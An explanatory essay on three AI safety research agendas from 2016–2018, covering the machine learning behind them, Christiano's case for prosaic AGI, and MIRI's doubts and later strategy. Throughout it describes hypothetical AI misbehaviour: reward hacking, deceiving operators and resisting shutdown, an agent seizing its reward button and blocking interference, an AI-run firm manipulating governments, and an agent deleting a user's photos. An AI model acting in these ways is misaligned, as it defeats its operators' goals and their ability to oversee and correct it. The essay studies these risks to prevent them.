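# What the AI Safety Research Agendas of 2016–2018 Assumed About Future AI Systems

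## The three agendas and the machine learning of their time

Technical AI safety is the study of how to build artificial-intelligence systems that do not cause unintended harm. Between 2016 and 2018, three documents set out research programs on this question for the machine learning of the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) named five practical problems. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, July 2016) named eight. In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, sorted the field under three headings: specification, robustness and assurance.

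The three agendas proposed research on machines that nobody had built. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) noted that researchers could only guess at the technology and structure of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks. Each agenda therefore had to make assumptions about such a system, and often left some of them unstated. A research choice is an implicit bet if its value depends on an assumption of this kind that the agenda does not argue for. These bets are easier to see with some knowledge of what machine learning could do in 2016, because most of the agendas' examples came from the machine learning of that time.

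### Machine learning in 2016

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer of the network multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next, and the last layer produces the output. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. A training program measures how far each output is from the desired one (the loss) and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many millions of these shifts, the network may do something useful, though nobody has written down how.

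In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. Taylor and colleagues cited an image-captioning system from 2015 as one of the recent successes. Its designers trained it on photographs with human-written captions to produce each caption one word at a time. A component called attention emphasized whichever part of the picture mattered for the next word. Training looks for weights $w$ that make the average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(f_w(x_i), y_i)$ small, where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ is the human caption and $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's caption.

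Reinforcement learning does without the right answers. An agent takes actions in an environment, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, at each step. The rule by which it turns observations into actions is its policy. Training searches for a policy that makes the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

as large as possible. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less.

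DeepMind's Atari players, which both 2016 agendas cite, fit this scheme. The environment was a video game, the observations were the screen's pixels, the actions were joystick moves, and the reward came from the score. The agent was not shown how to play. It began with random moves and became more likely to repeat those that led to points, but it kept making some random moves in case they worked better, which is called exploration. Taylor and colleagues also used the Atari setup to explain their worry that if the learner found a glitch that yielded a huge score, it would switch to exploiting the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about.

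AlphaGo, another DeepMind system, combined the two methods. Its designers first trained a network by supervised learning to predict the moves of strong human Go players. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for winning games against earlier versions of itself. During a match, the program also searched ahead through possible continuations, using its networks to choose which ones to explore. In March 2016, three months before *Concrete Problems* appeared, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

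### Concrete Problems

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote *Concrete Problems* while working at Google Brain, Stanford, UC Berkeley and OpenAI. The paper is about accidents, meaning cases in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it behaves in a harmful way that the designer did not expect. Much public discussion had focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and Amodei and colleagues thought that accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios. They looked for safety problems that were ready for experiments right away and would still matter as systems grew more capable. For concreteness, they discussed only reinforcement learning agents and supervised systems, but they allowed that AI might take other forms.

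"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as an example throughout. It sorts the robot's possible failures by where the design process went wrong.

If the designer writes down the wrong objective, the robot may cause negative side effects. For example, it may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room and its objective doesn't cover vases. The designer could penalize broken vases, but could hardly list everything else in an office that a robot can damage. The robot may also engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the objective. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes.

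The designer may instead know the right objective but be unable to evaluate it often. The owner might want an office that would please someone who spent a few hours inspecting it, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones, and it can only occasionally ask whether somebody has lost something. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called this problem scalable oversight.

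Even with a correct objective, a robot can cause harm while it learns. Safe exploration is the problem of letting it experiment without disaster. It can try different mopping strategies, for example, but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift is the problem of handling data that differs from the training data. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors may bring harsh chemicals into an office, or try to wash a pet with soap, without giving any sign that the setting is unfamiliar.

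For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments that a small laboratory could run. In one, an agent in a toy world would move a block past a new random arrangement of vases each time, and would have to learn to leave them standing without being explicitly told to. In another, an agent would receive its reward on only a random 10 percent of episodes, to test whether it could learn nearly as fast as with reward on every episode. For distributional shift, the paper suggested a speech recognizer, trained on a standard dataset, that could identify when its output on noisy or accented speech was likely to be wrong.

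### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Until 2016 it worked mainly on the mathematics of idealized reasoning, under an agenda from 2014. On 27 July 2016 it announced a second agenda in a post titled *New paper*, and planned to spend about half its time on each. Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote the new agenda. They asked which design principles would best keep a system's behavior in line with its operators' interests as it became more intelligent and autonomous. A later talk on the agenda, the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, described the aim as training a smarter-than-human system to carry out large, useful tasks, assuming that such a system would resemble the machine learning of the time in many ways.

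They open with the example of a system whose operators want plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. The operators might approve of a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies. They might well reject a plan to fill the world with robotic laboratories that run fast experiments and damage the biosphere. Both plans could lead to a cure, and the difficulty lies in writing an objective that favors the acceptable one. Taylor and colleagues saw two ways to make progress on this. Researchers could get better at stating what they want, which the authors called value specification, or they could build systems that stay out of serious trouble even when the stated objective is somewhat wrong, which they called error tolerance. The eight problems fall under one or both:

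1. Inductive ambiguity identification: getting a system to notice when its training data leave a case undecided, and to ask. The authors retell a parable about an army network for telling Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all the American ones from cloudy days, and the network had learned to judge brightness.
2. Robust human imitation: training a system to do what a trusted person would do after some thought, on tasks as hard as designing a new jet engine.
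3. Informed oversight: training a system to act in ways that an overseer can judge accurately. A program that writes novels could plagiarize, and a human reader more intelligent than the program might still not catch it.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: giving a system a goal about the world and not about its sensors. If the task is to put a sandwich in a room, a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale should not count.
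5. Conservative concepts: learning a concept that leaves out freak cases. A system that makes screwdrivers should make fairly average ones, even if extremely tiny ones would be cheaper.
6. Impact measures: penalizing large unintended changes. A system building a house for a homeless family should not strip the neighbors' houses for materials, but it should not treat the family's better prospects as damage either.
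7. Mild optimization: stopping once the goal is more or less achieved. A system with an order for 1,000 paperclips should not use every resource it can find to make doubly sure that there are 1,000.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's default reasons to deceive its operators, compete for resources or avoid being shut down. Such behavior helps with almost any goal, so a designer cannot count on a harmless-looking goal to prevent it.

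MIRI explained in the announcement that the first three limit a system's autonomy by bringing people into its decisions, while the other five are for cases where people cannot supervise. For example, suppose a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and the family cat in the kitchen. A robot with ambiguity identification would identify cats as an ambiguous case and ask whether they are food, while one with a conservative concept of food would not count them as food.

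The agenda's standard of success was stricter than usual for machine learning. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees like "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". They also rejected as a long-term solution any method that works only if the system fails to discover some fact or think of some strategy, since a much more capable successor might do both.

### DeepMind's framing

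Ortega and Maini's post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*, opened a blog for DeepMind's safety researchers, which Vika (2018) announced on 27 September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The post was more a scheme for arranging safety problems than a new list of them, and Ortega and Maini expected the blog's later posts to fit broadly within it. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and other DeepMind researchers had already published a list of eight problems in 2017, each with a small grid-shaped game to test agents on: safe interruptibility, absent supervisors, reward gaming, self-modification, side effects, safe exploration, distributional shift and adversaries.

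Under the specification heading, the guiding question is how to define a system's purpose. The scheme separates the ideal specification (what the designer wishes for), the design specification (the objective written into the system) and the revealed specification (the objective an observer would infer from its behavior). Gaps between the ideal and design specifications are design problems, which include side effects. Gaps between the design and revealed specifications are emergent problems, such as a system tampering with the mechanism that computes its reward. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates specification problems with a robot vacuum that earns reward for collecting dirt and discovers that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.

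Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances. Its sub-problems include distributional shift, unsafe exploration and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make a system fail. The vacuum lacks robustness if it breaks the first vase it encounters because it has not learned that vases are fragile.

Assurance covers what people can do once a system is running, through monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means inspecting the system, for example through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Enforcement means controlling it, for example by ensuring that operators can interrupt it without resistance from the system. The three headings spread beyond DeepMind, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, later used them to introduce the field in a series of briefs.

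### The same problems under different names

The agendas overlap considerably. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had seeded many of their initial ideas, and MIRI's announcement included a chart that matches the problems on one 2016 list to those on the other. The table follows that chart where it applies, and its last column places each problem under DeepMind's headings by meaning.

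| What goes wrong | Concrete Problems | MIRI's machine-learning agenda | DeepMind's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system does its task and damages the surroundings | Negative side effects | Impact measures | Specification (design) |
| The system scores well and defeats the purpose | Reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals | Specification (design or emergent) |
| People cannot check enough of what the system does | Scalable oversight | Informed oversight | Assurance (monitoring) |
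| Conditions in use differ from those in training | Distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification | Robustness |
| The learner tries something disastrous | Safe exploration | Not among the eight | Robustness |
| The system resists correction or shutdown | A remark under side effects | Averting instrumental incentives | Assurance (enforcement) |

These matches are rough, as MIRI itself said of most of the ones it drew. Scalable oversight is a problem because human feedback is limited, whereas informed oversight could be a problem even with plentiful feedback, because the system may be complicated and perhaps deceptive. Taylor and colleagues also saw reward hacking as a whole as one symptom of a wider problem, the failure to specify goals about the environment. Robust human imitation, conservative concepts and mild optimization have no counterpart among the five problems in *Concrete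 Problems*.

In 2018, Everitt and colleagues compared a larger set of agendas, including some from universities, and found much the same clusters. They grouped side effects and corrupted or gamed rewards together under the question of how to get an AGI to work towards the right goals.

### What followed, 2017 to 2026

In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design for processing text. Its central operation is attention, which the captioning system had used to pick out parts of a picture. The transformer uses attention to represent each word by weighing the other words around it. Transformers train efficiently on many processors at once, which made very large networks practical.

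That suited a method called pretraining. The developer takes an enormous quantity of existing text, most of it from the internet, and trains the network to predict each next word (strictly, each next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The loss for a text $x_1, x_2, \dots$ is

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

so the network does well when it gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. People need not label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. What comes out is a language model. It has no particular task, but in learning to predict text it picks up grammar, facts, styles and some ability to reason. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, three months before DeepMind's post, followed by GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. With GPT-3, users could often get a new task done by describing it in words or giving a few examples.

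A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as being helpful. Preference training addresses this. People look at two outputs, $A$ and $B$, and choose the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second network, the reward model, which assigns each output a score $r$ so that the predicted chance of a person preferring $A$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

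Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others published a version of this method in June 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in early 2022 to make a model that follows instructions, and in November 2022 released ChatGPT, which brought the combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning to the general public.

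Reinforcement learning has played a larger role since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model, with much of the reward coming from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct or a program passed its tests. During 2025 developers extended this training to agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files, search the web and use other software over many steps. As of late 2026, the leading systems are pretrained on a vast body of text, trained on human preferences, and given heavy reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. Programmers now leave them to work on a piece of software for hours at a time.

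## What each agenda claimed about where advanced AI would come from

In 2016 nobody knew whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would lead to AGI. It had produced programs that could caption images and beat a Go champion, but general intelligence might still have required quite different techniques. None of the three agendas claimed to know. They differed in how openly they discussed the question, and in how much of their research would lose its value if deep learning didn't lead to AGI.

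### How far the agendas relied on deep learning

Amodei and colleagues claimed the least about where advanced AI would come from. They used reinforcement learning agents and supervised systems as concrete examples, but expected similar issues in other kinds of AI. Someone who believed that deep learning would soon stall could have accepted these claims.

Amodei and colleagues gave more specific reasons for working on the problems in 2016. They expected three trends to make accidents matter more: reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and AI systems were gaining autonomy. They noted that some of the five problems only make sense for a reinforcement learning agent. Safe exploration is the obvious case, since it concerns the harm an agent could do while experimenting. They also suggested that side effects and reward hacking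 had received little study because earlier agents and their environments were too simple for either to do much harm. They called the trends possible amplifiers and allowed that safety problems could exist without them, but a reader who doubted the trends would have had less reason to start with these five problems.

MIRI's older research took no position on when AGI would arrive or whether it would resemble machine learning. But progress in deep learning had suggested to its researchers that fairly simple neural-network methods could be powerful and general. In its advance notice of the new agenda, MIRI proposed to ask what would follow if similar techniques produced AGI. The notice covered supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Pretraining on text is usually counted as a form of unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data. One of the eight problems concerned systems that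 imitate people at tasks such as answering questions in ordinary language. The condition was thus broad enough to include later language models, though MIRI didn't single them out.

Taylor and colleagues used "AI system" for artificial intelligence in general and "ML system" for systems whose algorithms are "qualitatively similar to modern machine learning techniques". Most of their eight problems are about ML systems.

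Jessica Taylor spelled out the assumptions in her slides of 6 August 2016 for the talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She listed three:

1. Future AI systems might be much like the machine learning systems of the day.
2. AGI might arrive within 20 years, and it is useful to concentrate on that possibility.
3. Research on building a task-directed AI is useful and tractable.

A task-directed AI pursues a fairly concrete objective, such as building a million houses, with some human help to clarify the goal and check its plans. Taylor contrasted it with an AI that learns human values and does whatever people would approve of after enough reflection. She hoped that the more modest, task-directed kind would be enough to prevent global catastrophes.

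Taylor also acknowledged that future systems would use new algorithms, data and hardware, so she and her colleagues generally looked at current systems and imagined more powerful versions of them. For example, an agent might receive a reward when somebody presses a button, which people do whenever the agent makes a sandwich. A somewhat more powerful version makes sandwiches more reliably. An extremely powerful version might seize the button, press it repeatedly, and stop anyone from interfering. This method keeps the training arrangement fixed and increases the agent's ability. It can reveal problems long before they occur, but if developers change the training arrangement, the predicted failure may never occur or may have a different cause.

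The word "might" in Taylor's list is cautious, but MIRI gave half of its research time to the new program, which is a better indication of how seriously it took this possibility. In its strategy for 2016 and 2017, MIRI planned the work under the assumption that highly capable systems would be qualitatively similar to then-current machine learning systems. MIRI also had other reasons for pursuing the work, including the hope that it would draw more machine learning researchers into the field.

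DeepMind's view of where advanced AI would come from is less clear. The statement of scope that Vika quoted when announcing the blog contains no forecast about technology. In it, Ortega and Maini wrote that the three areas were broad enough to usefully categorize ongoing and future research, and that their views would inevitably evolve. Their claim about the categories could be true whatever technology AGI uses, because one can ask of almost any machine whether its designers defined its purpose well, whether it withstands disturbances and whether people can monitor and control it.

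DeepMind's earlier practice was less neutral. The eight test games that its researchers published in 2017 were all reinforcement learning environments. Each game had two scores, a reward that the agent could see and a hidden performance function that measured what the designers wanted. The researchers called a problem one of specification if the two scores differed, and one of robustness if they agreed but the agent could still go wrong. This distinction is clear in the games because each has exactly one reward function to compare with the designers' wishes. It is less clear for a language model that developers train first to predict text, then to please human judges, and then to pass automatic tests.

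### Christiano's argument for prosaic AGI

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, made the fullest case for planning around existing techniques. He considered the possibility of "prosaic AGI", a system that can replicate human behavior and is built without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its developers would use known learning methods with more computing power, more data and a lot of tinkering. Christiano thought this should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what people want.

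Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent, without claiming it was likely, and found no convincing argument against the possibility. His main evidence was the history of the field, in which learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation had repeatedly done well against programs built on someone's theory of how to think. He guessed that a person in 1990, if forced to write down how an AGI might work, could easily have put 10 to 20 percent on the same cluster of methods, which would make guessing the rough form of AGI decades ahead difficult but not hopeless.

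Christiano argued that this possibility deserved the largest share of attention partly because of timing. If AGI came soon, it would more likely be prosaic, because people would have less time to discover something new. Alignment work would also matter more in that case, because few people would have done any before AGI arrived. He guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI came within 15 years as it would if AI came later.

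Suppose the chance of powerful AI within 15 years is 10 percent, and an hour of work is worth 10 units in that case and 1 unit otherwise. The early scenario contributes $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ unit to the expected value of the hour, and the later scenarios contribute $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so more than half of the value comes from the early scenario despite its low probability. Christiano said the factor of ten was a rough guess. With a factor of three, the early scenario would contribute only a quarter of the value.

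He also expected the work to be useful even if he was wrong. Any AGI that people eventually built would probably use many of the same techniques as a prosaic AGI, so researchers would have to deal with the resulting problems sooner or later.

The remaining worry was that nobody could do useful work without knowing the details of the future system. Christiano argued that this ignorance could slow the work only by a limited factor. If the most likely possibility has probability $p$, knowing the answer in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most $1/p$, even if work on one possibility is useless for all the others.

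For example, suppose researchers see five equally likely designs for AGI, so that $p = 0.2$. A year's work on a design is worth $V$ if that design arrives and nothing if it doesn't. A researcher who picks one of the five without knowing which will arrive can expect

$$0.2 \times V + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2V.$$

A researcher who knows the answer picks the right one and gets $V$. The advantage of knowing is therefore

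$$\frac{V}{0.2V} = \frac{1}{0.2} = 5.$$

A factor of five is a serious handicap, but people often work on important problems with worse odds. The handicap should also be smaller than that, because work on one design is usually of some use for the others. If the work keeps a third of its value when a different design arrives, a researcher who doesn't know which design is coming can expect $0.2V + 0.8 \times V/3$, or about $0.47V$, and the advantage of knowing falls to a factor of about 2.1.

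The bound holds only on average. In the extreme version of the example, four researchers out of five would spend the year on something useless. When readers asked about the formula, Christiano acknowledged that an unlucky researcher might have radically less impact than one who had known what to work on. The bound also depends on the value of $p$. If there were a hundred equally likely possibilities, the factor would be 100. Christiano thought the number of possibilities was small, because the details most likely to matter were large-scale decisions about a system's architecture, and there are only so many of those. In his view, existing alignment proposals depended little on the finer points of network design or optimization.

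He thought that if people built a superhuman prosaic AGI, they would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, because other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. He therefore pictured the danger as an organization with no human managers, run by a powerful reinforcement learning system that maximizes its profit. Such an organization might make better and cheaper widgets than any human company, but it might also manipulate governments and extort its rivals. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward signal. Developers knew how to make a system pursue an easily calculated number, such as profit, but had no comparable method for making it pursue what people actually want.

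The first part of Christiano's argument is that AGI might come from known learning methods. The second is that reinforcement learning would matter most, with an easily measured reward as the typical source of trouble. The systems of the early 2020s supported the first part much better than the second, since they got most of their general ability from predicting text. Reinforcement learning regained some of its importance after 2024.

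### MIRI's doubts

MIRI's researchers agreed that AGI might come out of machine learning. They doubted that anyone could align it if it did.

MIRI now calls its older agenda agent foundations. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set it out in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), which is about systems smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. MIRI wanted to understand what good reasoning and decision-making consist of before anyone built a machine that did them very well. One problem was how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. For instance, a reasoner that hasn't calculated the trillionth decimal digit of pi should presumably give about a one in ten chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences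 of what it knows, and the digit is already fixed by mathematics. In 2016 MIRI published a theory of how to assign such probabilities, called logical induction.

This puzzle arises for any reasoner, whether it is a neural network, a person or a machine that works on principles nobody has thought of yet. That made agent foundations the natural choice for someone who didn't want to assume that advanced AI would come from deep learning, and MIRI described it as more agnostic than the new agenda about when and how advanced AI would be developed. MIRI also wanted to start with the least understood long-term problems, because those seemed likely to need the most work and to change how researchers understood everything else. *Concrete Problems* had started instead with the long-term problems that were easiest to connect to existing research.

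Agent foundations was neutral about the technology, but it was betting that a theory of ideal reasoning would be finished before AGI arrived and that the people building AGI could use it. Otherwise, the theory would not help make AI safe. During MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, Soares described the space of possible smarter-than-human systems as enormous and varied, with only a small region of designs that anyone could align. MIRI explained there that it wanted to seed the field with ideas so that the first AGI developers could choose from designs that were easier to understand than those of 2016. It was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new techniques that were "more theoretically principled" than machine learning.

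A traditional chess program is principled in this sense. It considers its possible moves, the opponent's best reply to each, its own best answer to that reply and so on, and then picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Its programmers can explain any move by pointing to the search they wrote. A neural network gets its weights from gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts them by small amounts to reduce the loss, so its designers have no such search to point to and can't easily predict what the network will do when circumstances change.

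MIRI's *2018 update* used human evolution to explain why this was alarming. Evolution selected genes only for how well they spread, yet it produced human brains, which shows that it is possible to reach general intelligence without understanding it. But humans ended up wanting things that had gone along with reproduction in the past, rather than wanting to spread their genes. Once they were clever enough, they invented birth control and ice cream, which let them satisfy those wants without spreading genes. Similarly, developers might use a great deal of gradient descent to produce a generally intelligent system, and find that its internal goals were quite different from the objective they had trained it on.

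The evolution analogy is good evidence that such a mismatch can happen, but weaker evidence that it usually does. Evolution has produced only one technological species, and it couldn't inspect its creatures and correct them, whereas developers can choose the training data, test a half-trained system and start again. MIRI would answer that tests help only if developers understand what they are testing. MIRI expected that an AGI built on principles like those of 2018 would still be too opaque to align, even if such systems became much more robust.

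Christiano replied to this view in his 2016 essay. He argued that proving nobody can align prosaic AGI would require ruling out every method anyone might think of, and that no argument available at the time came close. He therefore thought it unwise to put a high probability on impossibility. If the problem was hopeless, that would be extremely important to find out, because humanity could not catch up on safety after building AGI and would have to rely on coordination to avoid a catastrophe. Strong evidence of this might persuade AI researchers to take coordination seriously. He concluded that people should work on the problem either way.

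His reply is a good argument for studying prosaic alignment. It doesn't settle whether others should have been looking for a different kind of AI at the same time, which was a question of how best to use the field's very few researchers. Christiano's essay also gives a reason to doubt that search. If developers can gain an economic advantage by running more powerful and less controllable systems, some will. A new kind of AI that is easier to align but much less capable per dollar might go unused. Taylor had allowed for this in her slides, where she wrote that task-directed AI should ideally not need much more computing power than its competitors.

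MIRI published a machine learning agenda despite these doubts. Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, later explained the agenda's assumptions by distinguishing three claims that are easily confused. The first is that AGI may come from techniques descended from current machine learning. The second is that working with machine learning concepts and systems can improve our understanding of alignment. The third is that people can align prosaic AGI without any deep new insight into intelligence. According to Bensinger, the agenda assumed some combination of the first two, but not the third.

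Christiano and MIRI could put the same probability on AGI coming from deep learning and still draw opposite conclusions. Christiano took that probability as a reason to find ways of aligning whatever deep learning produced, while MIRI's leadership saw a relatively pessimistic scenario, with little time left and poorly understood technology. The machine learning agenda was partly insurance against that scenario. The success of deep learning since 2016 confirms a premise that both sides took seriously, but it is little evidence of whether the resulting systems can be aligned, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

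### MIRI's search for something other than gradient descent

MIRI's work on the eight problems soon slowed, as key researchers left and others didn't find the problems tractable enough to focus on heavily. Bensinger wrote in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that the institute planned to spend the year on new research directions, and that Soares was handing over administrative work to have more time for research.

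The following year MIRI described these directions without technical details. Its researchers were looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align. They wanted methods as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but were not trying to match machine learning in efficiency or ease of use. Soares, writing for the group, warned that their algorithms would not be classifying cat pictures anytime soon. The team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell and kept most of its results private by default.

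Within two years of publishing an agenda for AI that resembles machine learning, MIRI had made it a priority to find a replacement for the core of machine learning. To explain how this could help if other people were building AGI by gradient descent, Soares and his colleagues said they mainly wanted to become less confused about concepts such as "optimization" and "aiming" a system at a task, and hoped to pass this understanding on to AGI's developers in time. They were optimistic about the research, and none of them expected it to fail soon.

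The project lasted about two more years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether the fault lay in how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that they were making progress too slowly given how close they thought AGI might be. His verdict did not cover the work on agent foundations, which continued in parallel.

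It is hard to conclude from this failure that no alternative to gradient descent exists. The effort was small by the standards of the field it hoped to replace, and MIRI expected to spend only a little over $7.4 million on all its work in 2020. Nobody outside MIRI could check the research, and Soares himself was unsure why it failed. The failure does show that waiting for an alternative was a poor plan if AGI was near. It also gave MIRI no reason for optimism about other people's work, and its leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen.

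In early 2024 MIRI reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shifted some of its staff's views further. The models were more impressive than those staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In 2016 Christiano had given a similar possibility a probability of more than 10 percent. By early 2024 MIRI had given up hope that technical research would be ready in time, and its main objective had become an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Christiano had argued that coordination of this kind would be necessary if prosaic AGI proved impossible to align. MIRI adopted this goal without the strong evidence of impossibility that he had hoped research might provide, mostly because it judged every other plan it knew of even less likely to work.

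### Illustrations and predictions

*Concrete Problems* used the cleaning robot as an illustration and focused on reinforcement learning for concreteness. Neither choice was a prediction about advanced AI, so it may be unfair to judge the paper by comparing its examples with current systems. This objection is even stronger for Taylor and colleagues, because their claim was conditional and isn't refuted if the condition fails.

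The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was an example, so the absence of office robots doesn't count against the paper. But Amodei and colleagues also predicted that similar issues would probably arise in other kinds of AI, and people can check that prediction. Conditional claims also affect how people spend their time. If the condition turns out to be false, years of work may be of little use even if the reasoning is flawless.

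Illustrations also affect research in unintended ways. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observed that the safety literature usually paired a risk with one particular kind of AI. The problem of interrupting a system, for example, was paired with a reinforcement learning agent. They counted *Concrete Problems* and DeepMind's test games among the landmark works that had to focus on specific designs, paradigms or levels of ability. One of their examples is the timing of actions. Most safety research on reinforcement learning assumed that the agent and its environment take turns, as in a board game, but in the real world events continue while an animal or robot is still deciding. Turn-taking was part of the standard mathematical model, so researchers who adopted the model for its convenience also adopted this assumption, whether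 or not they believed it.

Jacob Steinhardt, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, argued in a series of essays in 2022 that machine learning systems can change in kind as they grow. He compared this to uranium, which starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. Similarly, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. If more such changes were coming, studying current systems would miss some of the problems of their successors. Steinhardt recommended thought experiments about very advanced systems as a supplement to experiments, whose findings he thought often generalize surprisingly far. His argument is also a reason for caution about predicting future AI by imagining a stronger version of a current system, since the stronger version may differ in kind.

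One remedy is to write the assumptions down, as DeepMind did in a 2025 paper on the safety and security of AGI. Its researchers assumed that the current paradigm would continue for some time, that nothing in it would keep AI from surpassing human ability, that very capable systems might arrive by 2030, that AI could speed up its own development, and that abilities would grow without large sudden jumps relative to inputs such as computing power. They also explained how their plan depended on these assumptions. Because they expected no large jumps, they planned for the next few increases in scale and left much more powerful systems for later. Taylor and colleagues could not have accepted that plan, because they rejected methods that would fail on a far more capable successor. Readers of the 2025 paper can see where the two groups disagree and which part of the plan to revisit if abilities do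 jump.

For the agendas of 2016 to 2018, readers have to do some of this work themselves. Three questions help to separate what went right from what went wrong:

- Did the problem appear in the systems that people actually built?
- Did it have the cause that the agenda gave?
- Did the proposed methods carry over?

An assumption counts as fragile if its failure changed which problems mattered, what caused them or which methods applied. A failure can change one of these without changing the others. Suppose an AI agent is asked to free up space on a computer and deletes the only copy of the family photographs. This is a harmful side effect. *Concrete Problems* attributed side effects to an objective that covers the task and is indifferent to everything else. The agent may have been indifferent to the photographs, or it may have been trying to keep them and mistaken them for duplicates, in which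 case the cause was a factual error. The paper also suggested penalizing an agent for changes to its environment, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. In this case, a simple penalty of that kind would also count the deletions the user wanted as damage.

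## The assumption that agents start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error

A reinforcement learning agent of 2016 usually started with random weights. It had no information about vases, water or electricity, and could learn about them only by acting and observing what happened. This starting point accounts for much of the difficulty of two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, safe exploration and avoiding side effects. The agent may have to try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. It also has no reason to protect anything that its reward leaves out, because all its preferences come from the reward.

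### Learning that something is dangerous

Under epsilon-greedy, a common exploration rule, the agent chooses a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. Suppose a robot works along the edge of a pond, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and one of its four moves leads into the water. On each step, its chance of falling in because of a random move is $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$. Its chance of staying dry for 100 steps is $0.975^{100}$, or about 8 percent. It also learns little from one fall, because each round of training shifts the weights only slightly.

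An agent that explores by acting at random may lose some points in a video game, but a robot helicopter that does this can fly into the ground. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) suggested that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan for a long time, might be even more harmful, since a consistently bad plan can do more damage than random moves.

Engineers often dealt with the problem by programming in ways to avoid the dangers they knew about. For example, they could make the helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground, overriding its learned policy. This works if the list of dangers is short and complete, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues therefore reviewed more general options. The agent could practice in a simulator, start from human demonstrations, or explore freely only where people could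 undo even its worst action. It could also ask a person before doing anything risky, but it might have to ask too often, and it would need to know which actions were risky.

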